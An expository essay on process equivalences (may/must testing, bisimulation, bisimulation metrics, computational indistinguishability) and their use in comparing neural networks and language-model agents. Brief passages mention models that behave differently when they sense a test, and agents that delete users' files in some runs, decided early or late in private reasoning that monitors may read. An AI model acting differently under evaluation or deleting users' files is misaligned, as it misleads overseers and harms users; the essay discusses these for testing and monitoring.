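A system that makes random or unpredictable choices can pass a test on one run and fail it on the next. *Testing Equivalences for Processes* (De Nicola and Hennessy, 1984) defines three equivalences between processes. A test is itself a process that runs alongside the one being tested and can report success. A process may pass a test if at least one possible run succeeds, and it must pass if every possible run does. Two processes are equivalent in the "may" sense if they may pass the same tests, in the "must" sense if they must pass the same tests, and in the third sense if both are true.

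Suppose one drinks machine always serves tea after a coin, while another either serves tea or jams. A test inserts a coin, waits for tea and then reports success. Both machines may pass, but only the reliable one must pass. No test separates them in the "may" sense, because "may" equivalence depends only on traces, the sequences of actions a process can perform, and the two machines have the same traces. According to *Fair Testing*, "must" testing also depends on what a process can refuse to do and whether it can go on forever without responding.

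For a language model that always picks its most likely token, "may" and "must" coincide. Neither notion is much use for a model that samples from its full distribution, with no token at probability zero. Such a model can produce any text up to the length limit, so it may pass every test that some text passes, and it must pass only the tests that every text passes. All such models with the same vocabulary and length limit are therefore equivalent in both senses, however much their probabilities differ. Many services sample only from the most likely tokens, which makes some replies impossible, but a useful comparison of sampled models usually has to measure how often each reply occurs.

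### Contexts that read the code

Some programming languages let a function receive the text of its argument instead of the argument's value. Lisp programmers call such a function a fexpr. In 1998 Mitchell Wand proved that adding fexprs to the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language, makes contextual equivalence almost the same as having identical text. According to DAY's (2012) summary on a programming forum, in *Is contextual equivalence of a language with quote and eval, like Scheme*, two terms are then equivalent only if they differ at most in the names of their internal variables.

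Shutt (2015) demonstrates the problem with an operator called QUOTE, which returns its operand without evaluating it. The expressions 2 + 3 and 5 have the same value, so a compiler would normally replace 2 + 3 with 5. But QUOTE turns 2 + 3 into a list of three symbols and 5 into a single number, so a context that uses QUOTE can tell them apart by counting the symbols.

Shutt solves this by marking evaluation explicitly. In his calculus, "evaluate 2 + 3" is a different term from the bare expression 2 + 3. A context can inspect the bare expression as data, but the instruction to evaluate it remains interchangeable with 5. Terms with different texts can therefore be equivalent again, even though the language still has fexprs.

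The same distinction applies between a model that a company serves over the internet and one whose weights it publishes. Users of the service can only run the model, but anyone with the weights can also read them. A checksum of the weights file will be different for networks A and B, which differ only in the order of their neurons.

Compression also operates on the weights. The networks 1·ReLU(1·x) and 25·ReLU(0.04·x) compute the same function. If a program rounds every weight to one decimal place, the first network is unchanged, but 0.04 becomes 0 and the second network returns 0 for every input. Real quantization methods choose their scales more carefully, but they still work on the weights, so networks that compute the same function may not match after compression.

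### Finite tests for machines of limited size

A finite list of tests can prove equivalence if the tester knows enough about the alternatives. In 1956 E. F. Moore studied experiments on a sealed machine with a finite number of internal states. Each input produces an output and moves the machine to its next state. If two states of an n-state machine differ in behaviour, some sequence of at most n − 1 inputs will produce different outputs from them. Without a limit on the number of states, however, no finite experiment can identify the machine, because a larger machine could give the same outputs during the experiment and different ones afterwards.

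Tsun Chow turned this into a practical test procedure, the W-method, in 1978. The tester has a specification with n states, all reachable and no two equivalent. The tester must also know that the machine being tested has at most m states, and be able to reset it. Each test exercises one transition of the specification, then applies up to m − n arbitrary inputs, then applies a sequence that helps identify the current state. If the machine passes every test, it is equivalent to the specification.

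A turnstile makes a small example. When it is locked, a push gives "blocked" and a coin gives "click" and unlocks it. When it is unlocked, another coin gives "click" and changes nothing, while a push gives "open" and locks it again. A single push is enough to identify the state. If the machine in the box also has at most two states, three tests suffice:

| Inputs after a reset | Correct outputs |
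|---|---|
| push, push | blocked, blocked |
| coin, coin, push | click, click, open |
| coin, push, push | click, open, blocked |

Now suppose the builder made a turnstile that can store two coins and let two people through. It has three states, for zero, one and two stored coins, and it passes all three tests. It fails on "coin, coin, push, push", where the last output should be "blocked" but is "open".

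Allowing for one extra state raises the number of tests to six, including the one that catches the fault. For this turnstile, each further state doubles the number, so allowing for 20 extra states takes 3,145,728 tests. This growth is hard to avoid. For example, a turnstile that opens without a coin after one secret sequence of ten inputs needs only about ten extra states, but a tester who knows nothing about the secret has 1,024 sequences to try.

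### What a similar bound for neural networks would need

The number of states is too large to be a useful bound for neural networks. The recurrent network in the previous section had up to 2^16,000 states. With a language model's vocabulary, each extra state could multiply the number of tests by about a hundred thousand instead of two.

Limiting the number of neurons is not enough by itself. Any finite list of test inputs leaves gaps, and a network with three spare neurons can have a dip like C's in any of them if its weights can be as large and precise as necessary.

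A finite number of tests can limit how much two networks differ on untested inputs if there is a limit on how steeply their outputs change. Suppose that two networks each take one input, and that their outputs can never change by more than 100 per unit of input. A tester checks every 0.001 from 0 to 10, which takes 10,001 tests, and finds that the two networks' outputs match each time. Every other input in the range is within 0.0005 of a tested one, so each network's output can have moved by at most 0.05, and the networks differ by at most 0.1 anywhere in the range. With two inputs, the same spacing already requires about 100 million tests, and images would require too many to run, as they did for enumeration.

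A tester can instead limit the number of possible networks and ignore rare differences. For example, there are 16^1,000,000 networks with a given layout and a million 4-bit weights. A network that disagrees with the original on at least 1% of inputs passes t random tests with probability at most 0.99^t. Multiplying this by the number of networks bounds the chance that any such network passes. The bound becomes tiny at around 280 million tests.

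About 460 random inputs are enough to catch one particular network of this kind with 99% probability, as long as the tester draws them after the network is fixed. The longer list almost certainly catches every such network at once, so it still works if the developer saw it in advance. A public benchmark with a thousand questions lacks this protection. Neither list is guaranteed to catch C, whose dip is too narrow to reach the 1% threshold.

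### Contexts for a language model

Most contexts act on a language model by adding text to its input. A system prompt is a standing instruction that a developer places before the user's message. Earlier conversation, saved notes and the results of tools such as web search also reach the model as tokens. If two models gave the same next-token probabilities after every possible text, they would therefore behave alike in all these contexts, and under every sampling setting. No tester can cover every possible text, though, so it matters which contexts a test includes. A typical question-answering benchmark includes few of them:

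| Part of the context | What a typical benchmark does |
|---|---|
| User's question | varies it, over a fixed list |
| System prompt | uses one fixed prompt, or none |
| Sampling setting | fixes it |
| Tools | provides none, or one fixed set |
| Memory and earlier conversation | starts each question afresh |
| Later fine-tuning | leaves it out |

Benchmarks for agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps, vary more than this. A model's actions determine the tool results it receives, so two models soon get different inputs. But the set of tools and the instructions usually stay the same.

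Testing models at only one sampling setting can hide a large difference between them. Two of the classifiers in the first section chose the same top class, one with probability 0.40 and the other with 0.98. Two language models like these will get the same score on a benchmark that takes each model's most likely answer. If that answer is correct, users who sample from the full distribution will get a wrong answer 60% of the time from the first model and 2% of the time from the second.

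Tools can expose differences between models that a benchmark's scoring ignores. A benchmark may accept both "42" from one model and "The answer is 42" from another. A program that needs a bare number will work with the first reply but may crash on the second, so a developer can't safely swap the models even though they have the same score. A system prompt can separate models that agree without one, for example if only one of them follows an instruction to reply in French. Some models also react to signs of being tested, so the benchmark is itself a context that changes their results.

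Starting afresh for each question has the same weakness as restarting the program before every call to the forgetful function. In *Identity from the Outside*, Brunet (2026) uses contextual equivalence as an analogy for AI clones of a person's personality, with the judge as the context. Limiting the judge to k exchanges gives a series of equivalences that become finer, or at least no coarser, as k grows, and agreement on single questions is the case where k = 1. Brunet also separates the number of exchanges from the time they span, since ten exchanges over six months may reveal different things from ten thousand in a week. Brunet reports no experiments, but the point about length applies to any model that keeps notes between sessions.

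Fine-tuning differs from the other contexts because it acts on the weights, so even identical next-token probabilities after every text would not guarantee identical results. A network with one neuron is enough to show this. The networks 1·ReLU(1·x) and 0.5·ReLU(2·x) compute the same function, and both return 1 at x = 1. Train each for one step towards an output of 0 at that input, using ordinary gradient descent on half the squared error with a step size of 0.1. Each weight falls by 0.1 times the other weight:

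- In the first network, both weights fall from 1 to 0.9, and the output falls to 0.81.
- In the second, the output weight falls from 0.5 to 0.3 and the input weight from 2 to 1.95, so the output falls to 0.585.

Reordering neurons does not have this effect. If A and B are trained in the same way, they still differ only in the order of their neurons, unless the training method depends on that order. Contexts that fine-tune a model and then read its outputs can therefore distinguish some networks that compute the same function, but not every such pair with different weights. A developer who plans to fine-tune a replacement model needs to compare it with the original both before and after fine-tuning.

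## Bisimulation and matching behaviour step by step

Observational equivalence compares the results of complete programs. Drinks machines, operating systems and chat services never finish with a result, because they keep taking inputs and responding to them. Theorists compare such systems one step at a time, using bisimulation as the standard relation.

### Transition systems and the matching game

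A labelled transition system has a set of states, a set of labels and a set of transitions. Each transition leads from one state to another and carries a label for what an observer sees, such as "coin" or "tea". Montesi, Peressotti and Rademaker (2026), in *Hennessy-Milner Logic in CSLib, the Lean Computer Science Library*, define a bisimulation as a relation R between states that meets two conditions whenever s R t:

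- For every step from s to some s′, there is a step with the same label from t to some t′ such that s′ R t′.
- For every step from t to some t′, there is a step with the same label from s to some s′ such that s′ R t′.

Two states are bisimilar if some bisimulation relates them, and two systems are bisimilar if their starting states are.

Two systems can be bisimilar even if their states differ in number and name. *Relational Dualities and Bisimulation* (2026) gives the example of two buffers that can each hold one number at a time, one with two internal slots for the number and the other with three. A bisimulation between them pairs the two empty states, and pairs every state that holds n in one buffer with every state that holds n in the other, even though the slots can't be matched one to one.

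Bisimulation can also be described as a game between an attacker, who tries to show that two states differ, and a defender. In each round, the attacker makes a step in either system. The defender must then make a step with the same label in the other system. The attacker wins if the defender has no such step. The defender wins if the attacker has no step to make or if the game goes on forever. Two states are bisimilar exactly when the defender has a winning strategy.

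The standard example has two drinks machines. The open machine takes a coin and then offers both tea and coffee. The committed machine also takes a coin, but the coin moves it to a state that offers only tea or to one that offers only coffee. Both machines produce the same sequences, "coin, tea" and "coin, coffee". The attacker inserts a coin into the committed machine and picks the step to the tea-only state. The defender inserts a coin into the open machine. The attacker then switches to the open machine and takes coffee, which the defender can't match.

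A customer who wants coffee would also notice this difference, because the committed machine sometimes refuses. De Nicola and Hennessy's "must" tests from the previous section separate these machines for the same reason. But bisimulation also separates some machines that those tests don't. Suppose a customer pays, presses the only button and gets whichever drink the machine picks. An early machine picks when the coin goes in, and a late machine picks when the customer presses the button. No customer or "must" test can distinguish these two machines.

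The attacker still wins. After a coin has put the early machine in the state where it will serve tea, the attacker presses the late machine's button and picks the step that leads to coffee. The defender can press the early machine's button, but that machine will not serve coffee.

For finite systems, a computer can decide bisimilarity in polynomial time. It starts with all states in one group and keeps splitting any group whose members can't all reach the same groups with the same labels. If one label can lead from a state to several others, no polynomial-time algorithm is known for deciding whether two finite systems produce the same sequences, so bisimilarity is again easier to check even though it is the finer equivalence.

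### The tests behind bisimulation

If no customer can tell the early machine from the late one, bisimulation must correspond to a stronger class of tests. Matthew Hennessy and Robin Milner described this class with a small logic. Its formulas use "true", "false", "and", "or", and two operators for each label a:

- ⟨a⟩φ means that some step with label a leads to a state where φ holds.
- [a]φ means that every step with label a leads to a state where φ holds.

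The late machine, but not the early one, satisfies the formula ⟨coin⟩(⟨button⟩⟨tea⟩true and ⟨button⟩⟨coffee⟩true), which means that both drinks can still be possible after the coin goes in.

The Hennessy–Milner theorem applies to image-finite systems, in which each state has finitely many next states for any label. In such systems, two states are bisimilar exactly when they satisfy the same formulas. The formulas are therefore the test class for bisimulation. To carry out these tests, a tester has to explore all the alternatives from a state instead of watching a single run.

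One direction of the proof is a simple induction, and the other shows why the condition is needed. Suppose s and t satisfy the same formulas and s has a step with label a to s′, but none of the states t can reach with label a satisfies the same formulas as s′. Then for each of these states, some formula is true at s′ and false there. Joining these formulas with "and" and putting ⟨a⟩ in front gives a formula that is true at s and false at t, which contradicts the assumption that s and t satisfy the same formulas. If t could reach infinitely many states with label a, the joined formula might be infinitely long, which the logic doesn't allow. Montesi and colleagues have checked the whole proof with the proof assistant Lean.

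Hennessy and Milner noticed that the theorem can fail without this condition, according to *Bisimulation and Hennessy-Milner Logic for Generalized Synchronization Trees* (2017). For example, suppose one clock stops n ticks after its first tick, where n can be any whole number and is fixed at that first tick. Another clock can do the same, but can also tick forever. No formula separates the clocks, because each formula describes only a fixed number of steps. But the attacker can separate them by starting the endless run, since the defender has to respond with some n and loses when that run stops.

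### Probabilities and a tester who can make copies

Larsen and Skou (1989), in *Bisimulation Through Probabilistic Testing (Preliminary Report)*, extended bisimulation to systems with random steps. In a probabilistic bisimulation, two states belong to the same class only if, for each label, they have the same probability of moving into each class of states. They also described a matching set of tests. Van Breugel, Mislove and colleagues (2005), in *Domain Theory, Testing and Simulation for Labelled Markov Processes*, simplified these tests and proved that they match probabilistic bisimulation for a much wider range of systems.

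The tester has a sealed machine with a button for each label. When the tester presses a button, either it goes down and the machine's state changes invisibly, or it stays up. The tester can also copy the machine in its current state and experiment on each copy separately. Two states are bisimilar exactly when, for each such test, they have the same probability of passing.

Suppose a drinks machine's button works half the time. The late version of the machine randomly determines the outcome when the customer presses the button, while the early version does so when the customer inserts the coin.

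| Test | Late machine passes | Early machine passes |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a coin | 1 | 1 |
| Insert a coin, press the button | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Insert a coin, make two copies, press both buttons | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Insert a coin, make three copies, press all three buttons | 1/8 | 1/2 |

All tests without copying give the same results for both machines. With copying, the early machine's buttons either all work or all fail, while the late machine's buttons each work or fail independently.

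*Probabilistic Bisimilarity as Testing Equivalence* (Deng and Feng, 2017) gives an elementary proof for finite systems that shows why copies are enough. If a state passes a test with probability p, then m copies of it all pass with probability p^m. Testing one copy gives only the average of p over the states the machine might be in, but testing more copies also gives the averages of p², p³ and so on. Together, these averages determine how much probability lies on each positive value of p.

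In *A Testing Scenario for Probabilistic Automata*, Stoelinga and Vaandrager treat a system's behaviour as what an external observer perceives. Their observer can't make copies of the system, but runs it many times and uses statistical tests to compare how often each result occurs. This gives a probabilistic version of comparing sequences, which doesn't separate the early and late machines.

### Bisimulation metrics

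Exact probabilistic bisimulation is very sensitive. A button that works 50% of the time and one that works 51% of the time are as different, in a yes-or-no sense, as one that always works and one that never does. A bisimulation metric replaces the yes-or-no answer with a distance. Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, use this form, which comes from work by Ferns and colleagues in 2004:

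d(s, t) = |R(s) − R(t)| + γ · W(P_s, P_t)

R(s) is the reward in state s, a number that stands for whatever the tester cares about, so the first term is the difference the tester can observe immediately. P_s is the probability distribution over the states that follow s. W is the Kantorovich distance between P_s and P_t. Turning P_s into P_t means moving probability between states, and moving an amount p from state u to state v adds p · d(u, v) to a total. W is the smallest total possible. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later differences less weight.

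The formula uses d to define d, but it has only one solution because γ is below 1. A computer can approximate that solution by starting with all distances at zero and applying the formula repeatedly. Each application multiplies the remaining error by at most γ.

For the early and late machines, let the reward be 1 in the state "drink" and 0 in every other state, including "no drink". Both of these states lead to the same final state. With γ = 0.9, the distances can be worked out backwards:

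- "Drink" and "no drink" differ by 1 in reward and have the same future, so their distance is 1.
- After the coin, the late machine leads to each of these states with probability 1/2. A working early machine leads only to "drink". Turning one distribution into the other moves 1/2 of the probability over a distance of 1, so these two states are 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 apart. The same holds for a broken early machine.
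- Before the coin, the late machine has one next state, which is 0.45 from both of the early machine's possible next states. The starting states are therefore 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.405 apart.

By comparison, two late machines whose buttons work 50% and 51% of the time are only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.0081 apart. Under exact bisimulation, both pairs would count as different.

The early and late machines have the same expected reward, so the distance between two states can be large even when their average outcomes are equal. A small distance does guarantee a small difference in expected discounted reward, because the distance is always at least as large as that difference. *BiPACE* (2026), which describes a method for training language-model agents, therefore calls bisimulation a sufficient but conservative criterion for merging states without changing their value.

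If the tester can choose actions, the usual metric takes the largest distance over all actions. Agents choose their own actions, so *What Can a Leaderboard Certify?* (2026) compares agent systems with a recursive distance that follows the choices each system makes. This distance gives little information about situations the agents rarely encounter.

### When the text fixes the state of a language model

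We can treat the text so far, x, as the state of a language model. In one step, the model emits a token a with probability p(a | x), and the new state is the longer text xa. Two states related by a bisimulation must have the same probability of emitting any given token and landing in any given class of states.

Under this definition, two models M and N are bisimilar from the empty text exactly when they have equal next-token distributions after every text they can produce. The proof has two parts:

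- Suppose the distributions are equal. Pair each text x in M with the same text in N. Each token has the same probability in both models and leads from the pair (x, x) to the pair (xa, xa), so the pairing is a bisimulation.
- Suppose the models are bisimilar from the empty text. They must then give each first token the same probability. A token a leads to exactly one state in each model, so these two states must also be bisimilar. The same argument applies to the second token, the third and so on.

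If a user can supply any starting text, the distributions must match after every text, including texts the models would never produce themselves.

Bisimulation therefore adds nothing to the next-token tests from the first section. Kappé, Silva and Wagemaker (2025), in *Kleene Algebra*, prove the corresponding result for deterministic automata, which are bisimilar exactly when they accept the same sequences. In both cases, each symbol leads to only one next state, so the attacker has no hidden choice to exploit. Neither a recurrent network's hidden state nor a transformer's stored activations change this, as long as the text determines them.

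However, the model must choose the tokens, not the tester. If the tester chose them, as with the buttons, every model would accept every token with probability 1, so all models would be bisimilar. Van Breugel and colleagues point this out for machines that never refuse.

### Agents with memory or unseen reasoning

An agent can have a state that the visible text doesn't determine. Suppose a user asks two agents to toss a coin in secret and reveal the result later. One picks heads or tails immediately and writes it in a private note. The other writes nothing and picks only when the user asks for the result. Each reveals heads half the time, so both produce the same distribution of visible conversations.

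A tester can tell the agents apart by copying each one, including its private notes, before asking for the result. Two copies of the early agent always agree, while two copies of the late agent agree half the time. Copying only the visible conversation doesn't work, because the copied early agent would lack its note and have to pick again. An outside tester can therefore run this test only if the provider offers a way to save a whole session and resume it twice.

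The same difference matters to anyone who monitors agents. Suppose two agents each delete a user's files in 1% of runs, but one decides to do this in its private reasoning at the start and the other at the last step. The two agents are equivalent under tests that only count deleted files. However, someone who reads the private reasoning may be able to stop the early agent in time, while the late agent's reasoning contains no warning until the last step.

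Brunet considers bisimulation better suited than contextual equivalence to systems that interact without ever finishing. He also warns that the two coincide only under conditions that must be checked for each formal language. Here, whether they coincide depends on which programs are allowed as contexts, because programs that can copy the agents can tell them apart, while programs that only exchange messages with them can't.

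### Merging neurons

A feedforward network passes information through its layers once, with no continuing interaction, but a similar idea can make the network smaller. In *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction*, Prabhakar (2021) groups neurons in the same layer if they have the same activation function, bias and total incoming weight from each group in the previous layer.

Suppose neurons p and q always have equal values. Neuron u receives them with weights 1 and 3, and neuron v receives them with weights 2 and 2. Both pairs of weights add up to 4, so u and v also have equal values if everything else about them matches. We can then replace p and q with one neuron and u and v with another, connected by a weight of 4, and the smaller network will compute exactly the same function.

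Prabhakar's algorithm finds, in polynomial time, the smallest network that this kind of merging can produce. This is consistent with the hardness of deciding equivalence, because the algorithm misses many equivalent networks. For example, ReLU(x) + ReLU(2x) equals 3·ReLU(x), which needs only one neuron, but the algorithm doesn't merge the two neurons because their incoming weights, 1 and 2, differ.

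Prabhakar acknowledges that exact merging rarely shrinks a network much, and allows biases and total weights to differ by up to δ. Like ε-equivalence, the resulting relation is not transitive, so there may be no single best reduction. With δ = 0.2, neurons with incoming weights of 0.8 and 1.0 can merge, and so can neurons with weights of 1.0 and 1.2, but all three cannot merge together.

The error bound also grows quickly with depth. After k layers it is b · ((2a)^k − 1)/(2a − 1), where b is at least δ and, for ReLU networks, a is the largest number of neurons in a layer times the largest weight. (The theorem is printed with 2/a, but the recursion in its proof gives 2a.) With 50 neurons per layer, a largest weight of 1 and six layers, the bound is at least ten billion times δ. The real error may be far smaller, but Prabhakar reports no experiments that measure it.

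### Checking a compressed network

*Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks* (Xiang and Shao, 2022) uses "bisimulation" differently. Its approximate bisimulation error is essentially the tolerance in ε-equivalence, the largest gap between two networks' outputs on the same input, and the networks' intermediate steps don't have to match. To find this error, Xiang and Shao build a difference network like that of Stargalla and colleagues, then use verification software to bound its output.

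One test of the method compressed 27 of the 45 small networks in ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Each went from six hidden layers of 50 neurons each to two hidden layers of 10. If a compressed network satisfies a safety property with a margin at least as large as the error between its outputs and the original's, the original network must satisfy it too.

This proved 18 of the 27 networks safe. The results for the other nine were uncertain, and checking the original networks showed that six were safe and three unsafe. The method can't prove a network unsafe, so the originals of those three would have needed checking anyway.

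Xiang and Shao describe the time saved as significant. Checking all 27 original networks takes about 2,238 seconds, of which the nine uncertain ones take about 1,792. Checking the compressed networks first and then those nine originals takes about 1,805 seconds, roughly a fifth less. Xiang and Shao list no time for computing the errors, which requires analysing difference networks that contain the originals, so there may be no saving for a single property. The errors would be more useful for checking many properties of the same networks.

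### Smaller worlds for testing agents

Developers may want to test an agent in a simulated world before releasing it. In *AI in a vat*, Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) ask how small such a world can be without the agent being able to notice. The agent is now the tester of a system, which is the world. They model the world as a transducer, which takes an action from the agent and randomly produces an outcome and a new hidden state, with probabilities that depend on the action and the current hidden state.

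Merging bisimilar states gives a smaller world with exactly the same outcome probabilities for every sequence of actions. No agent, however capable, can detect the change from the outcomes, though one with a clock might notice a difference in speed.

Two bisimilar states must give the same probability to each combination of outcome and next class. Suppose one state produces 0 and moves to class C, or produces 1 and moves to class D, each with probability 1/2. Another state produces 0 and moves to D, or produces 1 and moves to C, also with probability 1/2 each. Both states give each outcome and each class probability 1/2, but a 0 leads to C from the first state and to D from the second. Rosas and colleagues' definition of bisimulation requires outcomes and classes to match only separately, so it would merge these two states. Their definition of a reduction correctly requires them to match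 jointly.

Merging bisimilar states doesn't always give the smallest possible world. For example, suppose a world shows either a red light forever or a blue light forever, with equal probability. One version starts in a state that shows red or blue at random, then moves to an always-red or always-blue state to match. No two of its three states are bisimilar, so none can be merged. But a version that starts at random in the always-red or always-blue state produces the same lights with only two states.

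Rosas and colleagues show that worlds can often shrink further if negative numbers are allowed in place of probabilities, but nobody can sample the states of such a world or easily interpret them.

The problem disappears if the world's state may depend only on past actions and outcomes. Merging bisimilar states then always gives the smallest such world. In it, two histories share a state exactly when they lead to the same predictions for every future sequence of actions. The world with the lights needs three states under this restriction, because nobody can know the colour before the first light. For a language model, two texts share a state if the model gives every continuation the same probability after both. Whether a trained model represents such states internally is a separate question that needs experiments.

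### Measuring how consistent an agent is

Abichandani and colleagues adapt the bisimulation metric to language-model agents, which can act differently in two runs from the same conversation. They replace the difference in rewards with a judgement of whether two actions agree. The score is 0 if each action implies the other, 1 if they contradict each other and 0.5 otherwise. Recursive semantic divergence is the expected total of these scores over two independent runs, with later steps discounted. If the divergence is 0.1, the next actions in two runs have at most a 10% chance of contradicting each other, and there is one meaning that the agent's next action has at least an 80% chance of expressing.

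An agent's divergence from itself measures randomness rather than equivalence, because it compares independent runs. An agent that picks between two contradictory actions with equal probability has an immediate divergence of 0.5 from itself. By contrast, a bisimulation metric puts every state at distance zero from itself, because it pairs outcomes to minimize the expected distance and can pair each outcome with itself.

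Abichandani and colleagues trained small Qwen models to reduce their divergence and tested them on two benchmarks for agents that use tools. They measured consistency as the spread of progress scores across runs divided by the average score. This ratio fell in seven of the eight model-benchmark pairs, and the agents' final progress improved in all eight. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the ratio fell from 0.90 to 0.44 on ToolSandbox and from 1.32 to 0.91 on τ²-bench.

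For the 7-billion-parameter model on τ²-bench, it rose from 0.78 to 0.89. On one task, the agent became more consistent at failing. The spread fell from 0.518 to 0.354, but average progress fell from 0.375 to 0.125, so the ratio of spread to average progress roughly doubled. This model's divergence, measured directly, fell by about half on ToolSandbox but barely changed on τ²-bench. All these figures come from the tests of the older Qwen models, which used only eight tasks per benchmark and eight runs per task, so a single task can easily move the results.

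These experiments compare runs of one agent. Using the same score to compare two agents would take more care. An agent that always picks the first of two contradictory actions has an immediate divergence of 0.5 from an agent that picks between them at random, but the random agent has the same divergence from an exact copy of itself. A tester would need to measure each agent's divergence from itself before treating the divergence between the two as a sign that they differ.

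## Computational indistinguishability and efficient testers

Observational equivalence and bisimulation put no limit on how long a tester may take. Two systems count as different even if finding the difference would take longer than the age of the universe. Cryptographers need a coarser equivalence, because someone with unlimited time can break almost any cipher by trying every key. They treat two sources of data as equivalent if no efficient algorithm can tell them apart.

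### Distinguishers and advantage

A distinguisher is an algorithm D that receives a sample x from one of two sources, P or Q, and outputs 1 or 0. Its advantage is the gap between how often it outputs 1 on the two sources:

Adv(D) = |Pr[D(x) = 1 when x comes from P] − Pr[D(x) = 1 when x comes from Q]|

A distinguisher that ignores the sample and tosses a coin has an advantage of 0, while one that always outputs 1 on samples from P and never on samples from Q has an advantage of 1.

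Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali introduced this idea in the early 1980s to define secure encryption. They required that no efficient algorithm could tell apart the encryptions of any two messages. In 1982 Andrew Yao extended the idea to other sources of data.

The old cipher DES shows why the definition has to limit the distinguisher's running time. DES uses a 56-bit key to turn each 64-bit block into another. Suppose a distinguisher is trying to tell DES with an unknown key from a random shuffling of all the blocks. It gets the output for one block, tries all 2^56 keys on that block, and outputs 1 if any of them gives the same result. It always outputs 1 on DES, but on a random shuffling it outputs 1 with probability at most 2^56/2^64, or 1/256. Its advantage is therefore at least 0.996. At a billion keys per second, the search takes a little over two years, but with a 128-bit key it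 would take about 10^22 years.

Cryptographers describe this growth with a security parameter n, which is often the length of the key. Each source becomes a family, with one version for each n. A distinguisher is efficient if its running time is at most polynomial in n. A function of n is negligible if, for every power c, it eventually falls below 1/n^c and stays there. For example, 2^−n is negligible and is smaller than 1/n^10 for every n from 59 up, but 1/n^10 is not negligible. Two families are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient distinguisher has a negligible advantage.

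### Two fixed networks

"Polynomial" and "negligible" describe how quantities behave as the security parameter n grows. A single pair of trained networks has no such parameter, so the terms are undefined for it.

For a fixed pair of networks, requiring that no efficient tester can tell them apart is also very demanding. Networks A and C from the first section differ only between 3 and 3.02. A tester that sends the input 3.01 and checks whether the output is 0 has an advantage of 1 after one query. This tester has the location of the dip built in, but it is small and fast, so any class of efficient testers probably includes it.

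A claim about two fixed networks therefore has to state a limit on the testers and the largest advantage they are allowed. The limit may cover a tester's size, running time, number of samples and how it chooses inputs. For example, a tester that looks for C's dip by trying random inputs between 0 and 10 has an advantage of about 0.18 with 100 inputs and 0.86 with 1,000.

### An advantage of 0.02

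Suppose a distinguisher outputs 1 on 51% of samples from P and 49% of samples from Q, so its advantage is 0.02. If a fair coin decides which distribution a sample comes from, and we guess P when the output is 1 and Q otherwise, we are right 51% of the time. In general, the proportion of correct guesses is 1/2 plus half the advantage.

A single guess is barely better than chance, but a tester who receives many independent samples from the same source can count the outputs and guess P if more than half are 1:

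| Samples | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| 1 | 51% |
| 100 | about 58% |
| 1,000 | about 74% |
| 10,000 | about 98% |

The number of samples a tester needs for a given accuracy is roughly proportional to 1 divided by the square of its advantage. With an advantage of 0.002, it would need about a million samples to be right 98% of the time.

These figures apply when both outputs are common. If the distinguisher outputs 1 on 2% of samples from P and never on samples from Q, its advantage is still 0.02, but a single 1 proves that the source is P. The chance of getting at least one in 230 samples from P is 99%. A tolerance of 0.02 on one sample is therefore a weak guarantee for a model that answers thousands of requests a day.

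### The hybrid argument and version drift

Suppose a developer updates a model ten times, and no tester in some class can distinguish any version from the next with an advantage above 0.02. Take any tester in the class, and let p₀, p₁, …, p₁₀ be the probabilities that it outputs 1 on a reply from each version. Then:

p₀ − p₁₀ = (p₀ − p₁) + (p₁ − p₂) + … + (p₉ − p₁₀)

Each of the ten terms is between −0.02 and 0.02, so the tester's advantage between the first and last versions is at most 0.2. By the same reasoning, a tester that has an advantage of 0.2 between the first and last versions must have an advantage of at least 0.02 between at least one neighbouring pair.

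Cryptographers call this the hybrid argument. They usually invent the intermediate versions, or hybrids, for the proof. For example, to compare N samples from P with N samples from Q, they replace the samples one at a time. If no tester has an advantage above ε on one sample, and testers can generate further samples from both sources themselves, no tester has an advantage above Nε on N samples. If ε is 2^−100, the advantage stays below 10^−20 even with a billion samples, but if ε is 0.02, the bound reaches 1 at 50 samples and rules nothing out.

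Real updates can reach the limit of 0.2. Suppose a chat model refuses 10% of a set of borderline requests, and each update raises this by two percentage points, so that the last version refuses 30%. A tester who only counts refusals needs about 5,300 replies to tell the first version from the second with 99% accuracy, but only about 80 to tell the first from the last. A developer who compares each version with the previous one on a few hundred replies will miss most changes. The developer can avoid this problem by keeping the original version and comparing every new version with it as well.

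However, updates don't always change the refusal rate in the same direction. If each one raised or lowered it by two points at random, the typical total change after ten updates would be about six points.

The argument also requires the same test class at every step. If a developer checks five of ten updates for changes in coding and the other five for changes in refusals, the results don't bound the total change in either.

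Computational indistinguishability of families is transitive because the sum of two negligible functions is negligible. With a fixed tolerance, transitivity fails as it does for ε-equivalence.

### Next-token training and bounded testers

Yao also showed that if an efficient tester can tell a source of k-bit strings from uniformly random strings, then some efficient algorithm can predict one of the source's bits from the earlier ones better than chance. The proof uses the hybrid argument, which replaces the source's bits with random bits one at a time.

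In *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, Cao and Vempala (2025) prove that training a recurrent network only to predict the next token can make the longer passages it generates indistinguishable from the training data to any tester of limited size and running time.

Cao and Vempala's tester reads the beginning of a real document, followed by k tokens that come either from the same document or from the model. It then outputs 1 or 0. Its advantage is the difference between how often it outputs 1 in the two cases, averaged over documents and over positions in each document. One tester might check grammar, and another whether each line of a calculation follows from the last. They point out that many evaluations of language models can serve as testers of this kind.

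The training goal is to minimize the next-token loss, which is the average of −log q, where q is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 1/2 has a loss, in natural logarithms, of about 0.69.

#### How a tester can improve the model

The main step of the proof uses a successful tester to build a better model. Suppose a tester outputs 1 on 30% of the model's passages and 10% of the real ones, so its advantage α is 0.2. The new model multiplies the probability of every passage on which the tester outputs 1 by e^−α, which is about 0.82, and then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. If the rates are the same after every beginning, the tester now outputs 1 on about 26% of the model's passages, closer to the 10% for real passages.

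In this example, the loss also falls by about 0.036 per passage of k tokens. Cao and Vempala prove that the loss per token always falls by at least α²/(4k), which here amounts to 0.01 per passage.

The factor k arises because passages starting at neighbouring positions overlap, so the new model can't adjust them all at once. Cao and Vempala sort the passages into k groups, with no overlaps within a group, and adjust the group on which the tester has the greatest advantage.

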